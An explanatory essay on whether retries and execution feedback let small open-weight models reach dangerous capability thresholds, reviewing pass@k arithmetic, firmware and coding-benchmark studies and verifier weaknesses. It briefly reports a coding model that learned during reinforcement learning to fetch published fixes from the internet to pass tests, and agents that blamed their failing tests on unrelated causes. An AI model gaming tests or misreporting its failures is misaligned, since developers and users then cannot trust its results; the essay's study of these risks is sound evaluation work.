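# Can feedback from running code let small open AI models reach dangerous capability thresholds?

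## Small open models, feedback loops and capability thresholds

A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. What it writes depends on its parameters, the billions of numbers that its developer sets by training. Some developers keep the parameters on their own servers and sell access to these closed models. Others publish the parameters of their models, called open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given date, and most of them are closed.

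Companies and governments have set capability thresholds for AI, which are levels of dangerous ability, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, at which a model needs extra safeguards. Many of these safeguards depend on the model being closed, so that the company hosting it can refuse requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Once other people have copied an open-weight model, its developer can't do any of this to their copies. The safety of open-weight models therefore depends heavily on whether the tests that developers and outside evaluators run around the time of release find everything the model can do.

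Small open models may not stay below dangerous capability thresholds, because what a model can do depends partly on how people use it. A model that has only one attempt at a program must get everything right without running it. The same model, with no change to its parameters, will solve more tasks if it can run the program, read the error message and try again. If retries can make up for modest ability, a model on a home computer might do things that seemed beyond it in tests that allowed only one attempt.

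### Open does not mean small

An open-weight model's parameters are public, but they may not fit on ordinary hardware. The strongest open-weight models are enormous. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that it scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of practical command-line tasks, just below Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (66.4%) and above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (58.2%). Moonshot published the weights in November 2026, but hardly anyone can run them at home. The technology journalist 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, calculated that the files take up about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits. A top gaming card has about 32 gigabytes of memory.

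A small open model is an open-weight model that fits on one consumer graphics card or a laptop, which in practice means up to roughly 35 billion parameters. Alibaba's Qwen4-35B-A3B, released on 4 December 2026, is at the upper end of this range. A compressed version runs on a single consumer card, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *阿里正式开源Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026). Inkling 2 Mini, from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, has 26 billion parameters and runs on a Mac with 32 gigabytes of memory. Product names don't reliably indicate size, since the same company's Inkling 2 Small has 594 billion parameters and needs data-centre hardware, according to Faisal's *Thinking Machines Ships Inkling 2 Mini* (2026).

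Qwen4-35B-A3B and Kimi K3.1 Pro are both mixture-of-experts models. Much of the network consists of parallel blocks, or experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The parameters used for a given token are called active parameters. In the Qwen model, each token passes through 8 of 256 experts plus one that all tokens share, so about 3.8 billion parameters are active, according to Faisal (2026) in *Alibaba Open-Sources Qwen4-35B-A3B, the First Open Qwen 4 Model*. Another 20.5 billion or so, not counted in the 35 billion, hold entries for short sequences of tokens. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 104 billion active parameters. The active count largely determines how fast a model writes, while the total determines how much memory it needs. Speed matters because every retry requires generating more tokens, so a model that writes quickly on cheap hardware can retry many times.

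Small models also improve over time. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on one gaming graphics card matched the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier.

### How the loop works

An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser. Suppose someone asks an agent for a program that sorts a folder of invoices by date. The agent writes a first version and runs it. The computer returns an error message showing that line 12 cannot read dates with slashes. That message goes into the text the agent is working from, and the agent rewrites line 12 and runs the program again. In this feedback loop, the agent acts, observes the real outcome and revises its next attempt, until something stops it.

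The loop may end because an attempt passes a verifier, which is whatever shows the agent or its operator that the attempt succeeded. Here, the verifier might be a set of test invoices with known dates. The loop may also end because the agent gives up, declares success when the program is still broken, or exhausts its token budget, the amount of text it may read and write during one attempt.

Feedback varies widely in how much it reveals. An error message that identifies line 12 narrows the search, while a bare "fail" leaves the agent to guess. Some experiments provide oracle feedback, which is information from the hidden grader. An agent working alone would often lack this information, so gains that depend on it may shrink outside the laboratory.

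*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes the process as one loop inside another. In the inner loop, the agent acts for up to *N* rounds and keeps a memory of its actions and their results. The outer loop wipes that memory and restarts the agent, up to *k* times. More rounds help an agent that is making progress but do little for one that is stuck repeating the same command, a failure common enough that Wei and colleagues mention it. Restarting gives a stuck agent a chance to try a different approach.

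### Feedback during a task and feedback during training

In the invoice example, the feedback loop helps with one task but doesn't change the model. What the agent learned about slashes is only in its working text, which disappears when the session ends, so the same model will make the same mistake next time.

Developers also use feedback to alter models. They give a model many tasks, check the results, and adjust its parameters to make successful behaviour more likely. This is how reinforcement learning works, and the changes persist in every later use. Moonshot AI made Kimi K3.1 Pro this way, by putting an earlier model, Kimi K3, through a much larger round of such training across hundreds of subject areas. Wei and colleagues count the computation for the two uses of feedback separately. Deployment-time compute is spent while the agent is working and helps mainly with the current task.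 Adaptation-time compute is spent beforehand on improving the agent and helps with a wider range of tasks.

The distinction matters more for open-weight models than for closed ones. The owner of a closed model decides what further training it gets, but anyone with the hardware can train an open one further. A developer's tests on release day therefore cover only the published version. Such training is limited, at least in its simplest form, because the model learns only from its own successful attempts. If it never succeeds at a kind of task, it has nothing to learn from for that kind of task.

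### Counting attempts with pass@k

The usual measure of what retries buy is pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all *k* fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, and so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A model that solves a task once in twenty tries (*p* = 0.05) looks weak in a single test, but it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 tries. Smaller values of *p* require many more tries. At *p* = 0.001, it takes about 3,000 to reach a 95% chance of at least one success. If *p* = 0, repetition does not help.

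Nobody knows *p* exactly, so researchers estimate pass@k from a record of attempts. Running *k* attempts once and seeing whether any succeeds gives a very noisy answer. The standard remedy, which *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) traces to the 2021 paper on OpenAI's Codex model, is to run a larger number *n*, count the *c* successes, and work out what share of all possible groups of *k* contains at least one of them:

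pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways of choosing *k* things from *n*. With 2 successes in 10 attempts, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five contain no success, so the estimate of pass@5 is 78%.

### A task of twenty steps

Real work has many steps, and in theory this is where feedback helps most. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 20-step programming job only 12% of the time if every step must be right (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12). If the model can check each step and try up to three times before moving on, each step succeeds 99.9% of the time and the whole job 98% of the time.

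A weaker model with a 50% chance of success at each step has about one chance in a million of completing every step without retries. Allowing three tries per step raises that to 7%, and allowing ten raises it to 98%.

| Tries allowed per step | Strong model (90% per try) | Weak model (50% per try) | Weak model, one step impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 0.0001% | 0 |
| 3 | 98% | 7% | 0 |
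| 10 | over 99.9% | 98% | 0 |

The last column matters most, because a model that cannot do one of the twenty steps at all will fail the task even if it can do the other nineteen.

Nearly all of the weak model's gain comes from feedback on intermediate steps. If the only test comes at the end, it shows whether the whole job worked but not which step went wrong. The strong model then needs about 30 complete runs to reach the same 98%, while the weak model would need around four million. With a check after every step, the weak model finishes in about 40 tries in total, an average of two per step.

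*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) starts from the premise that a long task should be split into the smallest possible pieces, with an agent handling one at a time. It also notes that small gains in per-step accuracy can exponentially increase the length of task a model can finish. The multiplication above shows why. At 99% accuracy per step, a model has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error, and at 99.9%, about 690.

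### Where the assumptions fail

The table assumes that tries are independent, that the verifier is perfect, and that going back to try again carries no penalty. Each assumption is false in some cases, and they fail in different ways.

Assuming that attempts are independent is reasonable for fresh attempts at one task, but *p* varies from task to task, and an average hides this. If a model's average success rate is 5%, 50 tries would raise it to 92% if the model has a 5% chance on every task, but would leave it at 5% if the model always solves one task in twenty and never solves the rest. Small models do seem to have persistent blind spots. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined rough numerical estimates from such models and found that a model's errors recurred on the same questions and in the same direction, so 30 answers from one model were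 worth about 1.1 independent ones. That figure does not carry over directly, because averaging estimates is different from searching for one success, but it is a reason not to treat 30 tries as 30 independent chances.

Successive steps are not independent either. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested models on looking up numbers and keeping a running total over many turns. The models were nearly perfect at looking up and at adding when tested on each separately. When one long task combined the two, accuracy per turn fell as the turns went by, even for models that had done 100 turns without trouble. Assuming a constant 90% success rate per step therefore overestimates how well a model will do on a long task. An agent that sees its failed attempts may do better than it would if attempts were independent, if it learns from them, or worse, if it repeats them.

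When a verifier accepts wrong work, more tries cannot fix the error. If it accepts one wrong answer in ten, a step that passes is correct with probability *p* / (*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*)), which is 98.9% for the strong model and 90.9% for the weak one. Over 20 steps, the chance of getting every step right falls to 80% for the strong model and 15% for the weak one, even with unlimited tries. Working on each step in isolation makes this worse, because the model never revisits earlier steps. *LEAD* (2026) identifies this as the weakness of extreme decomposition, in which local errors become irreversible.

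Finally, some environments can be reset. The agent's operator can return them to their starting state, so a failed attempt uses only compute. For example, someone examining a program on their own machine can copy the file and begin again as often as they like. A login page that locks the account after several wrong passwords is different because the failures change the situation. Wei and colleagues call resettable environments "non-stateful". They set *k* = 1 for all others, so the attacker gets one run and has to do any practice elsewhere.

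The calculation also leaves out planning, which may matter as much as the other omissions. The twenty steps were given in advance, but an agent on a real job has to work out what the steps are, and a model that would succeed at every step might still never identify them.

### What repeated attempts achieved in 2024

The modern argument owes much to *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), which tested the simple method of asking a model the same question many times and checking whether any answer is right. Its best-known result is on SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bug reports from public software projects, each with tests that show whether a repair works. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open-weight model, fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt at each and 56% with 250 attempts at each. The best system at the time, which combined two closed models, fixed 43%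 with one attempt at each.

Five attempts per bug with the DeepSeek model also solved more bugs, and cost less, than one attempt with OpenAI's GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With the same agent software for all models, the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the bugs for $10.80 in total, GPT-4o solved 24% for $39, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

These results do not quite show that a model small enough for a home computer can outperform the best closed models. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 is open, but with 236 billion parameters it is not small. Much smaller models did gain in the other experiments. Given up to 10,000 tries, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 8 billion parameters, outperformed GPT-4o's single attempts at competitive programming. The comparison with DeepSeek-Coder-V2 also gave the closed models only one attempt against its 250, and they would presumably have improved with 250 too.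 Finally, Brown and colleagues counted a bug as fixed if the code passed the benchmark's own tests, which a programmer facing a new bug does not have.

The results also support the warning about averages. If every bug had the same 15.9% chance of being fixed on each attempt, 30 attempts would have fixed more than 99% of them, but 44% remained after 250. Similarly, Gemma-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, solved 0.02% of competitive programming problems with one try and 7.1% with 10,000. If every problem had been equally likely to be solved, it would have reached 86%. The eight Pythia models, with up to 12 billion parameters, solved none of these problems in 10,000 tries. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training data held too little code. For such a model, *p* is zero or too small to matter in practice.

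Generating a correct answer is of little use if the user cannot identify it among the other samples. On a set of mathematics problems without an automatic checker, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer for 82.9% of problems with 100 samples and 98.4% with 10,000. When a majority vote or a scoring model chose the answer, the largest improvement over that range was from 40.5% to 41.4%. Software tests were also imperfect checkers. For 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems, they gave inconsistent results on the same code, although removing those problems barely changed the overall scores.

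Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) turned the problem with verifiers into a general objection in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, which first circulated as *Inference Scaling fLaws*. They collected at least 200 solutions per task from each of a range of models on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. They ran the solutions that passed the exercises' ordinary tests through a far more thorough set, and some failed. One solution, for instance, turned decimal numbers into whole ones, an error the ordinary tests missed because they contained only whole numbers. Weaker models produced such false positives at higher rates than stronger ones.

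This means that even unlimited retries can at best raise a weak model's accuracy to the share of its test-passing solutions that are correct. If a strong model's first answer is correct more often than that, the weak model cannot catch up, however many times it tries. Several models in the study were in this position relative to GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues then weighed the harm of wrong answers that pass the tests against the benefit of correct ones. When a false positive did four times as much harm as a correct answer did good, the best number of tries was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even if computation was free. Models tend to solve the easy tasks in the first few tries, and on the hard tasks that remain, a solution that passes is more likely to be wrong. The pattern was less severe for some model families than for others, and the researchers could not explain why.

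How far the objection applies depends on the verifier. A program that checks formal mathematical proofs accepts no false ones, so it imposes no such ceiling. Wei and colleagues, whose team included Stroebl, hold that attacks on computers resemble proofs in this respect because the intruder either has obtained the secret file or has not. Success is just as clear in a capture-the-flag task, a security puzzle whose solution is a hidden string. Their view seems right for the final outcome, but less clearly so for the intermediate steps, where an agent may not know whether it is getting closer. The 20-step sum showed how much a weak model needs that information.

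Both 2024 studies examine repeated attempts with nothing carried over from one to the next. Brown and colleagues expected that showing a model the results of running its code would improve its solutions, but they did not pursue the idea.

### Three readings of the question

There are at least three ways to interpret the question of whether feedback lets small open models reach dangerous capability thresholds, and people can easily mistake evidence about one interpretation for evidence about another.

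In its weakest form, the question is whether a small model does better with feedback than without it. In the 20-step example, feedback raises the weak model's chance of success from one in a million to 98%.

It is harder to say whether a small model matches a frontier model that has the same loop. In the table, the strong model leads by 12 percentage points without retries, by 91 with three tries per step, and by about 2 with ten. A loop can therefore widen the gap between two models before nearly closing it, and an experiment that stops at three tries would support the opposite conclusion from one that continues to ten. A fair comparison has to give both models the same tools and budget, which the comparison of 250 attempts with one did not do.

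For safety, the most important question is whether a small model, with whatever feedback loop its user can run, reaches a fixed level of danger, regardless of how it compares with the frontier model. If that level were completing the 20-step job half the time, the weak model would reach it with five tries per step (53%), however far ahead the strong model was. A small model a year behind the frontier could be dangerous if the frontier had crossed that level two years before, and even one that matched the best model of its day could be harmless if neither had reached it.

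## A firmware experiment that varied feedback and model size

In *Closed-loop evaluation of LLM agents for embedded software development*, García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues (2026) gave small and large models the same tools and varied how much feedback they received. The models wrote firmware, the software built into devices such as thermostats and pump controllers. Firmware suits the question because it can compile without errors and still switch a pump on at the wrong moment. An agent has to run the code against changing sensor readings to find such mistakes.

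Two of the seven models, OpenAI's gpt-5.4 and the smaller gpt-5.4-mini, were closed. The other five were open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, with between 2 and 35 billion parameters, and the researchers ran all five on one gaming graphics card, an Nvidia RTX 4090. The largest, qwen3.5-35B-A3B, is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion of its parameters for each token. The other four are dense models, which use all their parameters for every token.

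Every model used the same agent software and had up to an hour per run. The models wrote code for the ESP32, a cheap microcontroller, and an emulator (a program that imitates the chip) ran it. The emulated chip received sensor readings from a simulated tank or heating chamber and sent back commands, both as lines of text. The simulations contained no randomness, so any difference between two runs of the same task came from the model.

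The experiment used five tasks of increasing difficulty. The easiest was a tank controller that had to turn a pump on when the level fell below 30, turn it off when the level rose above 80, and leave it as it was in between. It also had to turn the pump off if a reading was garbled or none had arrived for a second. The hardest was a filter tank that moved through timed stages of filtering, settling and draining, and had to start again correctly if something disturbed it partway.

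The researchers varied the feedback in four steps:

- **Blind submission.** The agent submitted its firmware once, without the tools supplied for testing it.
- **Self-checking.** The agent could build the firmware, run it on the emulator and write its own tests as often as it liked. It still had only one submission and learned nothing from the hidden grader.
- **Pass/fail feedback.** The agent could submit repeatedly, and each time it learned whether the hidden tests had passed.
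- **Detailed feedback.** The agent could submit repeatedly and also received details of what had failed.

The last two conditions supply oracle feedback. Each combination ran three times, for a total of 420 runs. The table shows passes out of 15, with the shortfall relative to gpt-5.4 in brackets.

| Model | Blind submission | Self-checking | Pass/fail feedback | Detailed feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
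| gpt-5.4 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 14 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 10 (3) | 8 (6) | 12 (3) | 11 (3) |
| qwen3.5-27B | 8 (5) | 9 (5) | 9 (6) | 12 (2) |
| qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 4 (9) | 4 (10) | 8 (7) | 10 (4) |
| qwen3.5-9B | 2 (11) | 2 (12) | 3 (12) | 7 (7) |
| qwen3.5-4B | 0 (13) | 2 (12) | 1 (14) | 2 (12) |
| qwen3.5-2B | 0 (13) | 0 (14) | 0 (15) | 0 (14) |

When the models could test their own code, the 27B model and gpt-5.4 each gained one pass, so the gap between them stayed at five. Pass/fail feedback didn't help the 27B model. Only detailed feedback narrowed the gap much, to two passes. The 35B model didn't improve when it could test its own code, but it doubled its score with pass/fail feedback and reached 10 with detailed feedback.

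### How much the numbers can bear

The experiment had only fifteen runs for each combination of model and feedback, which the researchers calculated was enough to reliably detect differences of about 45 percentage points or more. The 27B model's rise from 9 passes to 12 is a difference of 20 points. Even its 33-point deficit against gpt-5.4 in self-checking is uncertain, since the two confidence intervals overlap. The five local models together passed 14 of 75 runs in blind submission, 17 in self-checking, 21 with pass/fail feedback and 31 with detailed feedback. Because these totals combine more runs, the evidence that the largest increase came with detailed feedback is stronger than the evidence for any single gap in the table, although all of these runs share the same five tasks.

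gpt-5.4 was also close to the maximum score. It failed one self-checking run out of 15, which left detailed feedback almost nothing to improve, so a small model that gained anything was bound to catch up. On harder tasks gpt-5.4 might have gained as much or more. (The UK AI Security Institute's study of larger test budgets looks at what correctness signals do for frontier models.) In addition, the hidden tests that supplied the detailed feedback also graded the result, so a model could pass by mending the particular faults they exposed.

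Self-checking runs were supposed to allow only one submission, but the researchers' records show an average of 6.6 hidden evaluations per run for the 9B model and 12.7 for the 4B model. The paper does not explain why. If those evaluations gave the models any information, their self-checking scores are too high, though each model passed only two runs.

### Checking one's own work and repairing under guidance

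The tank controller shows how an agent can test its own code and still submit faulty firmware. Suppose it tests the firmware at level 20, where the pump should turn on, and at level 90, where it should turn off. Both tests pass, so the agent submits. But the firmware also turns the pump off at level 50, halfway through filling, because the agent overlooked the rule to leave the pump's state unchanged in the middle band. García-Carrasco and colleagues call such results "false greens", and their hidden tests covered the middle band and the one-second timeout.

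The loop in this example runs properly, but the verifier is poor. When an agent writes its own tests, it will tend to repeat any misreading of the specification in both the code and the tests, so the tests don't catch the error. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) points out that a wrong test can also lead the agent to "repair" correct code.

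García-Carrasco and colleagues conclude that the 35B model can often repair its code once the grader has pointed it to the error, but is much weaker at building its own checking loop. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examines similar models more closely and locates the weakness slightly differently. It tested ten models, three of which also appear in the firmware study, as agents on 89 command-line tasks. The researchers found the point at which each agent first had a complete solution, rebuilt that solution in a fresh environment and graded it, then compared the true grade with what the agent's own checks had shown.

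| Model | First solution correct | Wrong first solutions detected | Detected errors repaired | Final solution correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 70% | 24% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 21% | 66% | 33% | 46% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 20% | 72% | 25% | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 50% | 75% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49% | 58% | 71% | 78% |

The small models detected a larger share of their errors than the frontier models did, possibly because their errors were cruder, but they were worse at repairing them. Despite their higher detection rate, the small models' solutions were less likely to be correct when their checks found nothing wrong. For the 9B model, such solutions were correct only 30% of the time, against 64% for GPT-5.5. This is mostly because so many of the 9B model's first solutions were wrong. If they had been correct as often as GPT-5.5's, and its checks had remained as effective,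 the figure would have been about 75%.

The two studies are easier to reconcile if detecting a fault and understanding it are separate skills. A small model can often detect that its program has produced something odd without working out why. Detailed feedback from a hidden grader narrows down the fault, which the model may be unable to do alone. This explanation is plausible but uncertain, because the tasks also differ. The weakness may be shrinking in some models. Qwen3.6-27B, from the next generation, repaired 55% of the errors it detected, although Qwen3.6-35B-A3B repaired only 31%.

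Frontier models also write code that passes their own tests but fails hidden ones. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave ten agents, built on large models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, software features to develop over several stages, with hidden tests at each stage. When an agent's last test of its own work passed, the hidden tests for the new behaviour passed 52.7% of the time. The rate over all stages was 50.4%, so the agents' own tests gave almost no information about whether the hidden tests would pass. Agents ended 367 stages with a failing test, and in 87.5% of those they blamed the failure on something unrelated or already broken. They seldom checked this by running the same test on the original code.

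### A larger firmware study with better instruments

If weak evidence is the problem, better tools for gathering it should help even when the grader reveals nothing. *EmbedGym* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 598 firmware tasks and eight models. At the lowest level of feedback, agents saw only compiler messages. At the next, they could also run the firmware on an emulator and read the text it printed. At the highest, they could also change the sensor readings, press buttons and inspect each component while the firmware ran. Agents never saw the hidden tests. Of 60 sampled programs, 59 behaved the same way on physical boards as in the simulation.

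Reading printed output raised the overall pass rate by only 0.9 points, because agents fixed 7.1% of tasks but broke another 6.1% that had been passing. One program was supposed to switch a sensor between ultraviolet and ordinary light, but never entered the ultraviolet mode. Its output showed an ultraviolet reading of zero, which is what a working sensor would show indoors, and the agent took this as success. An agent that could turn up the simulated ultraviolet light saw the reading stay at zero and found the bug.

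Full interaction helped every model. Muse Glimmer 30B, an open-weight model about the size of the 27B Qwen model, completed 79% of tasks with full interaction, up from about 65% with compiler messages alone. The frontier model GPT-6.1 Sol rose from about 94% to 98%. The experiment by García-Carrasco and colleagues could not have detected a gain as small as 14 points, so its flat self-checking scores do not contradict this result.

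Whether the small model caught up depends partly on how the gap is measured. With interaction, the difference in pass rates fell from 29 points to 19. But Muse Glimmer went from failing about five times as often as GPT-6.1 Sol to about eleven times as often, because the frontier model eliminated a larger share of its failures. GPT-6.1 Sol also did better with only compiler messages than Muse Glimmer did with every tool.

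More computation did not make up for poor feedback. Pooled across the models, pass rates reached 89% with full interaction but stayed near 80% without it, even when agents used ten times the computation they had needed to produce a first working build.

The agent had actively tested its firmware in 97% of the 501 runs that still failed with full interaction, but it often used its tools poorly. In 43% of the failures, the simulator's output showed the bug and the agent missed it. In another 35%, the agent had tried only normal inputs, so its tests passed despite the bug, as with the tank controller.

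### Compression and reasoning

García-Carrasco and colleagues compressed all five local models to 4 bits per parameter and switched off their reasoning mode, in which a model writes out its working before it acts. OpenAI set the corresponding options for its own models. Compression and the lack of reasoning could both have reduced the small models' performance.

Evidence on compression is mixed. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared 4-bit and 16-bit versions of several coding models that could run their programs, and found little difference in final accuracy, although compression made one model, Devstral, use its tool less. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) cites earlier work in which 4-bit compression reduced performance by 1% to 3% on tool use but by 10% to 15% on realistic applications. The firmware tasks are probably closer to the realistic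 applications. A loss of that size would matter, but it would explain less than half of the 27B model's deficit in self-checking. Many people compress such a model to fit it onto a home computer, so a test of the compressed version is the relevant one for them.

Switching off reasoning may have lowered scores more, or not at all. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, using 45 coding tasks and three kinds of agent software. The model's score fell 11 points with one kind and stayed about the same with the other two. Luo and colleagues left reasoning on, and their 27B model still scored 32 points below GPT-5.5. The firmware study's settings may therefore exaggerate the gap, but they are unlikely to have created it.

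### The cost of search and the lower size limit

The 27B model's self-checking runs used an average of 6.9 million tokens and 109 tool calls, compared with 0.42 million tokens and 36 tool calls for gpt-5.4. That comes to about 11.5 million tokens per successful run for the 27B model and 0.45 million for gpt-5.4. The two systems count tokens differently, so the threefold difference in tool calls is a more reliable comparison. A run of the 27B model is still fairly inexpensive for someone with a suitable graphics card, because it took 26 minutes on average.

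The smaller models used more tokens in their search. Across all four conditions, the 4B model used 11.6 million tokens per run, nearly three times as many as the 27B model, and passed 5 of 60 runs. The 2B model used 55 million per run, submitted firmware in only eight runs, and passed none. In the self-checking condition, it made almost a thousand tool calls per run, looping for most of the hour without producing firmware to grade.

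In this study, the minimum size for any success was between 2 and 4 billion parameters, and the minimum for useful work was considerably higher. All the self-checking passes by the 4B and 9B models were on the tank controller. No local model solved the filter tank except the 27B one, which did so once in 12 runs across the four conditions. These models resemble the weak model in the 20-step example, for which one step was impossible.

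Neither total nor active parameter count predicts the models' ranking. The 35B model has fewer active parameters than the 9B model but passed more runs, 26 out of 60 compared with 14. It has more total parameters than the 27B model but passed fewer runs, since the 27B model passed 38. The 35B model's advantage over the 27B model was speed. It made its first submission after 12 minutes on average, compared with 18.

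For very small models, even accurate feedback can be worse than none. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, gave models up to eight retries at short programming exercises. Some retries started afresh from the original question, while others included the model's failed program with either the real test results or a bare notice that it was wrong. The 1.5B model eventually solved 75% of the exercises by starting afresh and 69% with the test results. The 3B model also did better with fresh starts, and at 7B the two methods were about equal. The real test results did not help measurably more than the bare notice at any size.

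Verma attributes this to anchoring. A model that could see its failed program wrote nearly the same program again in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% when it started afresh. Using full-precision weights did not change the 1.5B model's penalty. Many studies compare feedback only with a single attempt. By that comparison, feedback would have seemed to help the 1.5B model by 12 points, but the whole gain came from having more tries. The exercises were single short functions, however, and on a longer task, starting afresh also discards whatever the agent had already got right.

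## Small models on software repositories and everyday coding work

Most programming work involves changing existing software, often spread over thousands of files. The programmer has to find the relevant code, change it without breaking anything else and check the result. Some models with few active parameters score close to much larger ones on the standard tests of this work, but the evidence that they can finish ordinary jobs is more mixed.

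### A model trained on the results of running code

The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, March 2026) describes a coding model with 80 billion parameters, of which only 3 billion are active for each token. It runs as fast as a small model, but it is hard to call it small because it needs much more memory. At 4 bits per parameter, its files take up about 40 gigabytes, which is more than a top gaming graphics card can hold.

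The team trained the new model on execution feedback, meaning the results of running code. They collected about 800,000 real repairs from GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and planted a similar number of bugs in working projects. Each task included a runnable copy of the software and tests that distinguished the broken version from the repaired one. The new model first learned from transcripts of a larger Qwen model's successful attempts at such tasks. Later it attempted tasks itself and was trained on the results with reinforcement learning.

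During reinforcement learning, the model came to go through the feedback loop more times per attempt, with the average rising from 50 turns to 130. It also learned to cheat in some attempts by fetching the published fix from the internet to pass the tests, until the team blocked the commands it used to do this.

### SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench

The 2024 experiments on repeated attempts used a smaller version of SWE-bench. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that for each problem, the model gets a real bug report and the code from before the fix. Two hidden sets of tests then grade its work, one that fails until the bug is gone and one that checks that everything else still works. An agent can run the project's existing tests and write new ones, but, as in the self-checking runs of the firmware experiment, it gets no feedback from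 the hidden tests.

SWE-bench Verified has 500 Python problems that engineers reviewed for fairness. Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro is harder and has 731 public tasks in four programming languages, according to *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). Terminal-Bench gives an agent a task at a computer's command line, then tests the final state of the machine.

The Qwen Team ran its own model and six others with the same agent software on each benchmark. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model completed.

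| Model | Total parameters (active) | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | undisclosed | 78.2 | 51.6 | 57.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | undisclosed | 76.0 | 50.5 | 51.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1,000 billion (32) | 73.2 | 47.3 | 49.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 671 billion (37) | 70.2 | 46.0 | 39.3 |
| GLM-4.7 | 358 billion (32) | 74.2 | 45.1 | 37.1 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 230 billion (10) | 74.8 | 40.8 | 32.6 |
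| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 80 billion (3) | 70.6 | 42.7 | 36.2 |

On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-Coder-Next matched DeepSeek-V3.2, which has eight times as many parameters, and came within 8 points of Claude Opus 4.5. It trailed Opus by 9 points on SWE-bench Pro and by 21 on Terminal-Bench. The gap may be wider on Terminal-Bench because both versions of SWE-bench closely resemble the repairs the model trained on, while Terminal-Bench covers other kinds of work. The Qwen Team says a gap remains on large, complex projects and that the model may need more turns to reach a solution. The team also wants to explore capture-the-flag competitions and exploiting software flaws with future models.

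The 8-point gap between Qwen3-Coder-Next and Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified probably understates the difference between them. OpenAI audited 138 problems that one of its models often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. Many had tests that reject correct repairs. If neither model solved any of those 82, Qwen3-Coder-Next failed 65 of the remaining 418 problems and Opus 4.5 failed 27. The real counts will differ somewhat, because models solve some flawed problems from memory. Every frontier model that OpenAI probed could reproduce parts of some problems or their official repairs.

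The best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9% by February 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting it and recommended SWE-bench Pro. Frontier models' scores on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The 80.3% score is nearly twice Qwen3-Coder-Next's, although the agent software may have differed. OpenAI then estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too, and withdrew its recommendation. Terminal-Bench has since reached version 4.0, so the scores given earlier for Claude Opus 5.5 and other current models are not comparable with those in the table.

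### Delegating work to a local model

Vaibhav Jain, an independent engineer, spent July to October 2026 trying to get useful coding work out of open-weight models. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Jain, 2026) reports trials in which Claude Opus 5.5 either did a task itself or delegated the coding to a local model with about 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. When it delegated, Opus wrote the instructions, inspected the returned code and applied it if it was suitable. Hidden tests then checked the result.

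The first set had five small tasks in TypeScript, a language for web software, each run three times. Opus passed all 15 runs when it wrote the code itself. With Qwen3-Coder 30B as the local model, 12 runs passed, or 14 when Opus could also split a task into parts. The second set had 15 tasks, also run three times each. Opus passed all 45 runs when it wrote the code itself. With Nvidia's Nemotron Cascade 2 as the local model, 12 runs passed, one of them only after Opus had rewritten the code. With Qwen3-Coder 30B, none of the 45 runs passed.

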